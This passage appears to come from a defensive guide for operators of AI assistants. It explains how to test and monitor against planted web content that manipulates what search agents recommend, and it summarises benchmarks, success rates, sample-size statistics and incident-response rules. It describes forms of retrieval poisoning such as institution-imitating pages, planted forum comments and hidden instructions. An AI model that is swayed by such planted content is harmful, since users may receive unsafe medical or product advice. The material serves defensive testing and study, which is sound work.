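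Researchers rarely test defences against attacks designed to beat them. Of the 34 studies that Luo and colleagues reviewed, 14 tested a defence, and almost none designed such an attack. Nimase and colleagues acknowledge that no attack in GEO-BENCH was tuned against their language-model judge, so its detection rates may be too favourable. An operator should tell its testers how the defences work, give them several rounds of feedback, and score their best text on questions they haven't seen. It should also report the number of attempts, because a defence that fails on the second try is much weaker than one that fails on the two-hundredth.

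Small changes to the surrounding software can also distort a result. In GEO-BENCH, the same texts gained far less under a different scoring script. The two scripts differed in how they formatted the prompt, listed the products and worded the question, among other things. Nimase and colleagues didn't test these changes separately, so it isn't clear which mattered most. An operator should test with its real prompt and shuffle the passages, using the same orders with and without the planted text.

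A public score for the underlying model can also be a poor guide to how the finished assistant will perform. Chen and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash in a basic search agent and in the OpenClaw assistant with its default set-up. Pages that imitated an institution succeeded 27% of the time in the basic agent and about 59% of the time in OpenClaw. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, those attacks succeeded less often in OpenClaw than in the basic agent. The team didn't identify which part of OpenClaw was responsible.

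Invented names may inflate the success rate, because each one is a data void. The agenda-seeding experiment partly avoided this by giving the attacker's product invented competitors with honest reviews. For the medicines assistant, the testers could ask a general question, such as which supplements help with sleep, so that the invented capsule competes with real ones. They could report those results separately from the results for questions that name the capsule.

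The planted texts may also resemble each other in ways that real attacks don't. If one language model writes them all, a filter may learn to recognise that model's writing style. Chen and colleagues had people review their 264 planted files to remove such traces.

A language model that judges the answers may accept the same false claims as the assistant. Chen and colleagues asked the tested models to rate the credibility of their own answers on consumer technology from 0 to 1. For answers that had recommended the attacker's product, the models' average rating was 0.61, compared with 0.30 from a separate judge that wasn't told about the attack. For the other answers, the ratings were much closer, at 0.80 and 0.75. The separate judge was also a language model, so its scores may be wrong too. In a medicines test, a pharmacist should read every apparent endorsement and a random sample of the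 answers that the judge passed.

A filter's success rate at stopping attacks means little unless the same report also gives the number of honest pages lost and legitimate questions refused at the same settings, because a filter that deletes every page would stop every attack.

### How many questions are enough?

Suppose the testers ask 100 supplement questions and the assistant never endorses the planted compound. The true rate could still be well above zero. For a test with n independent questions and no successes, the upper end of the Wilson 95% interval, a standard range for proportions, is:

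z² / (n + z²), where z = 1.96

With 100 questions, this gives 3.84/103.84, or 3.7%. The common shortcut of dividing 3 by the number of questions gives a lower figure, 3%, because it is a one-sided limit. The table applies the Wilson limit to the medicines assistant's 500 supplement questions a month.

| Questions tested with no endorsement | Highest plausible rate | Answers affected per month |
|---|---|---|
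| 35 | 9.9% | 49 |
| 100 | 3.7% | 18 |
| 381 | 1.0% | 5 |
| 1,917 | 0.2% | 1 |

A test of 381 questions is manageable, since the service receives more than that in a month. Showing that an attack would affect no more than one answer a month takes nearly four months' worth of questions. One endorsement in 100 test questions raises the upper limit to 5.4%, or 27 answers a month.

The formula applies to independent questions. If the testers use 20 questions in five wordings each, the 100 results are related, and in the worst case they contain no more information than 20 independent results, which would raise the limit to 16%. Liu and colleagues reported that Perplexity repeated no markers in 35 answers about the invented concept, with an upper limit of 9.9%. But these answers came from asking the same five questions on seven days, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. In GEO-BENCH, 729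 targets came from 83 product lists, so Nimase and colleagues treated each list as a unit when they calculated their intervals.

Low exposure can hide a model's weakness in the same way. If the planted text reached the assistant in only 20 of the 100 runs, the testers have 20 observations of how the model handles it, and a model that endorsed the compound in 16% of exposed runs could plausibly have passed.

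Comparing two versions of the assistant takes even more questions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 10% to 5%, the testers need about 430 questions for each version if they use separate samples. Asking both versions the same questions usually reduces the number. None of these limits covers an attack that the testers didn't try.

### What public benchmarks cover

Operators don't have to design every test themselves. Luo and colleagues compare nine benchmarks relevant to research agents, including GEO-BENCH and SearchGEO, the 13-model test by Chen and colleagues. Four others bear on the medicines assistant: HAE-GEO, Agent-Fence, WASP and a version of SafeSearch designed for attacking search agents.

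| Benchmark | What it tests | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| SearchGEO | Whether models endorse products from planted results | Whether a search would return the pages |
| GEO-BENCH | How far edited text moves an item up a list | The search itself and repeated rounds of research |
| HAE-GEO | Whether search agents recognise, check and recover from planted pages | The live web, planning and report writing |
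| SafeSearch | How agents respond to one unreliable site among real results | Whether the site would rank |
| Agent-Fence | 14 kinds of attack, across all stages of an agent's work | The quality of the research |
| WASP | Whether web agents follow hidden instructions | Persuasion without instructions, and long reports |

HAE-GEO is useful because it records where an agent goes wrong. Its agents searched among 72,039 clean pages and 770 planted ones. According to Luo and colleagues, planted pages that supported each other made the agents worse at recognising suspicious evidence. Agents told to verify claims checked more, but they rarely corrected a claim they had already accepted. In SafeSearch, which has 300 test cases, the most vulnerable system failed 90.5% of the time, and hard-to-verify misinformation was the most dangerous kind.

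None of the 34 studies planted content and followed it all the way through a commercial deep-research product. The studies also use more than ten incompatible measures of success, so a 20% rate in one study can't be compared with 20% in another. Only Agent-Fence measures the cost of attacks that make an agent run up large bills through endless research. Luo and colleagues want researchers to share frozen copies of the web and a common way of adding planted pages, which would make results easier to compare.

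A benchmark can help an operator choose which models to test, but it can't replace a test on the operator's own questions. For example, only 11 of SearchGEO's 44 questions are about health. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had no failures on those 11, but for any one kind of attack, that result is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to 26%.

### Monitoring the live assistant

Tests done before launch go out of date when attackers, search rankings or the model change. The operator can detect some of these changes by asking a fixed set of questions, worded the same way, at the same hour every day. For the medicines assistant, the set might contain 60 questions based on dangerous combinations, likely data voids and past incidents. Software would save each answer with its retrieved passages and compare them with those from previous weeks.

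Daily checks matter because planted text doesn't appear every time. If it affects 30% of the answers to a question, one check has a 70% chance of missing it, but seven daily checks have only an 8% chance of all missing it. The fixed set of test questions can't reveal problems with questions it doesn't contain, so the operator should also review a fresh random sample of users' questions each week.

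Alerts on newly cited domains can catch an attacker's new website. If the 60 daily answers draw on 300 sources and 2% come from unfamiliar domains, a pharmacist has six sources to check a day. These alerts would miss the Cornell attack, which used pages that the agents already retrieved. The operator needs a second alert for changed passages on familiar pages, and a third for product names that have never appeared before.

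Liu and colleagues suggest several further signs of paid placement. One is an account that suddenly changes subject, as when someone who has only written about cars starts recommending supplements. Others are near-identical posts on several platforms, posts published within minutes of each other, and unusually fast citation of a new page. The researchers haven't tested how well these signs work, and an honest product launch could produce most of them. The signs justify having a person review a page, but shouldn't trigger automatic removal.

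Users can report what the monitoring misses. Each answer needs a report button that saves the answer and the passages it used, since the same question may get a different answer an hour later. A pharmacist should see reports of possible harm the same day. A lack of reports is weak evidence of safety, because someone who believes a false answer has no reason to complain. Attackers can also file reports. For example, a seller might complain about a page that warns against its capsule, so a complaint alone shouldn't be enough to remove a source.

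### When planted content gets through

Suppose a user reports that the assistant called the sleep capsule safe to take with blood thinners, and a pharmacist traces the claim to a recent forum comment. The operator should first save the evidence, because the comment may disappear. It should then block the page and delete any stored copies, including saved answers that the assistant might reuse. Next, it should search its logs for other answers that relied on the page.

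The people who received those answers need a correction. If the service can identify them, it can contact them directly. Otherwise, it can publish a notice and show the correction to anyone who asks about the capsule. The operator should also ask the forum to remove the comment, since other assistants may be reading it.

A removed claim can also resurface in other assistants. After the Fudan team deleted its posts, citations of the invented product shifted from Qwen to Doubao and Yuanbao. A question about the claim therefore belongs in the daily test set, in several wordings.

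Staff will find it easier to restrict a popular service if they agreed on the conditions in advance. For the medicines assistant, these might be:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| A pharmacist confirms one planted safety claim | Block the source and limit that subject to approved sources during the investigation |
| Two unrelated sources plant claims on one subject within a month | Keep the restriction until the assistant passes a new test |
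| Someone reports an injury and the cause is unclear | Stop answering on that subject and refer people to a pharmacist |
| The retrieval logs or daily checks stop working | Turn off live search until they work again |
| The supplier changes the model or search system | Repeat the test before the public uses the new version |

The operator also needs a rule for reopening a subject. Testers could ask 381 new questions using the method that got through, and ask all 381 again using each of their own variations on it. The operator would reopen the subject only if none of these tests produced an endorsement, which would limit the plausible endorsement rate for each method to about 1%. If the service can't do that much testing, it can keep the subject restricted and let pharmacists answer the questions that the approved sources don't cover.
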